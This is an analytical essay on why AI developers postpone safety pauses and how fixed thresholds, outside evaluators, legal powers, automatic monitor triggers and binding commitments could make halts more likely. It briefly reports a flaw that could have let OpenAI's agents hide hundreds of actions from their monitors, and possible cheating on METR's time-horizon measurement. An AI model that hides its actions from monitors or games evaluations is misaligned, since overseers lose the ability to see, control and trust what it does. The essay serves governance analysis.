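Suppose a pause would still prevent the expected loss of 30, but its cost could differ from the 10 assumed so far. The holder who counts future losses at 80 percent would pause immediately if the cost were below 5. If the cost were between 5 and 30, the holder would keep postponing, although pausing at once would be best. Someone who had only seen this holder carry out pauses that cost 1 or 2 would have no reason to expect it to postpone more costly ones.

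The real pauses were also partial. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the August pause. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That expense is lasting, but it is far smaller than the loss from giving up frontier training for a year.

Anthropic's November delay is a slightly better test, because no incident forced the company to act. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is half of it, but a year-long halt would be four times as long as the lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's shares were up 8 percent, though other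 news could explain the rise.

Finally, the developers mostly needed to complete engineering work, such as isolating a network or deploying a monitor, but a long halt might depend on a research problem that nobody knows how to solve. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner says developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. When nobody can tell how much time is enough, people who want to resume can more easily argue that the work is done.

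### Four ways to make action more likely

Fixed thresholds can work when the required step is specific and feasible. Anthropic's old policy required stronger protections, mainly against the misuse of models to make chemical and biological weapons, once its models reached a certain level of capability. The company put these protections in place in May 2025 and says the policy pushed it to develop better filters. The same approach failed at higher levels, where the safeguards were vague or were ones that a single company could not achieve alone. A threshold also does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

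Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to deny that the developer has crossed a threshold. Without them, the developer largely evaluates itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, declares one of the company's public safety goals complete almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison of two ways to find weaknesses. Evaluators need continuing access as well as independence. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Even a thorough evaluator cannot stop a training run unless someone gives it the power to do so.

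A law can provide the power to halt a model's development or use. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mathur proposes letting regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Regulators would not lose revenue from a halt, but they could still postpone an unpopular order. The standard of proof therefore matters. Calvin criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it appeared to set an extremely high bar for blocking development.

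Automatic triggers leave the least room for procrastination. Anthropic's evaluation monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can help because human reviewers may dismiss a valid warning, as happened when automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments at Anthropic. The reviewers took the warnings for false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

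OpenAI's rule for internal training relies more on people to act. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under OpenAI's description, a person still has to make the pause happen, although Fortune (2026) calls it automatic.

An automatic stop is easiest to justify for a single task because a false alarm does little harm. An automatic national halt could depend on a disputed measurement. For example, whether GPT-5.6 Sol set off a trigger at a 100-hour time horizon could have depended on how METR counted cheating.

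### The cost of binding oneself

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a plan hard to abandon. It protects against procrastination but also limits the freedom to act on later evidence. Anthropic's original policy, for example, required stricter safeguards once a model had certain skills needed to copy itself and operate independently. By October 2024 the company had concluded that the level of skill it had first considered did not justify those safeguards. A permanently binding rule would have forced it to adopt them anyway.

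The running example shows what this freedom is worth. Suppose perfect evidence is due next month and the survival chance is 90 percent. One holder stays free to choose, a second must halt today, and a third must follow the earlier 90 percent test next month, even if better evidence contradicts it.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Better than staying free if the free holder would fail to act in more than |
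|---|---|---|
| Stay free and always act on perfect evidence | 5.7 | – |
| Must halt next month if the 90% test gives an alarm | 8.8 | 13% of the cases that call for a halt |
| Must halt today | 10 | 18% of the cases that call for a halt |

Binding is worthwhile here even for a holder who would usually act, because each failure to act raises the loss from 10 to 100. The break-even points would be higher if the rule used a worse test.

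The holder can keep more freedom by committing only to an initial stop and requiring a new decision to resume. Procrastination then prolongs the halt instead of preventing it. Anthropic used a version of this rule in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. The risk of this rule is that a halt continues after good evidence has made it unnecessary.

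Another option is to let holders tighten a trigger immediately but require several months' notice before they loosen it. New evidence could still change the rule, but a company could not relax it in the week a model reached it. Anthropic's policy requires board approval for changes but allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.
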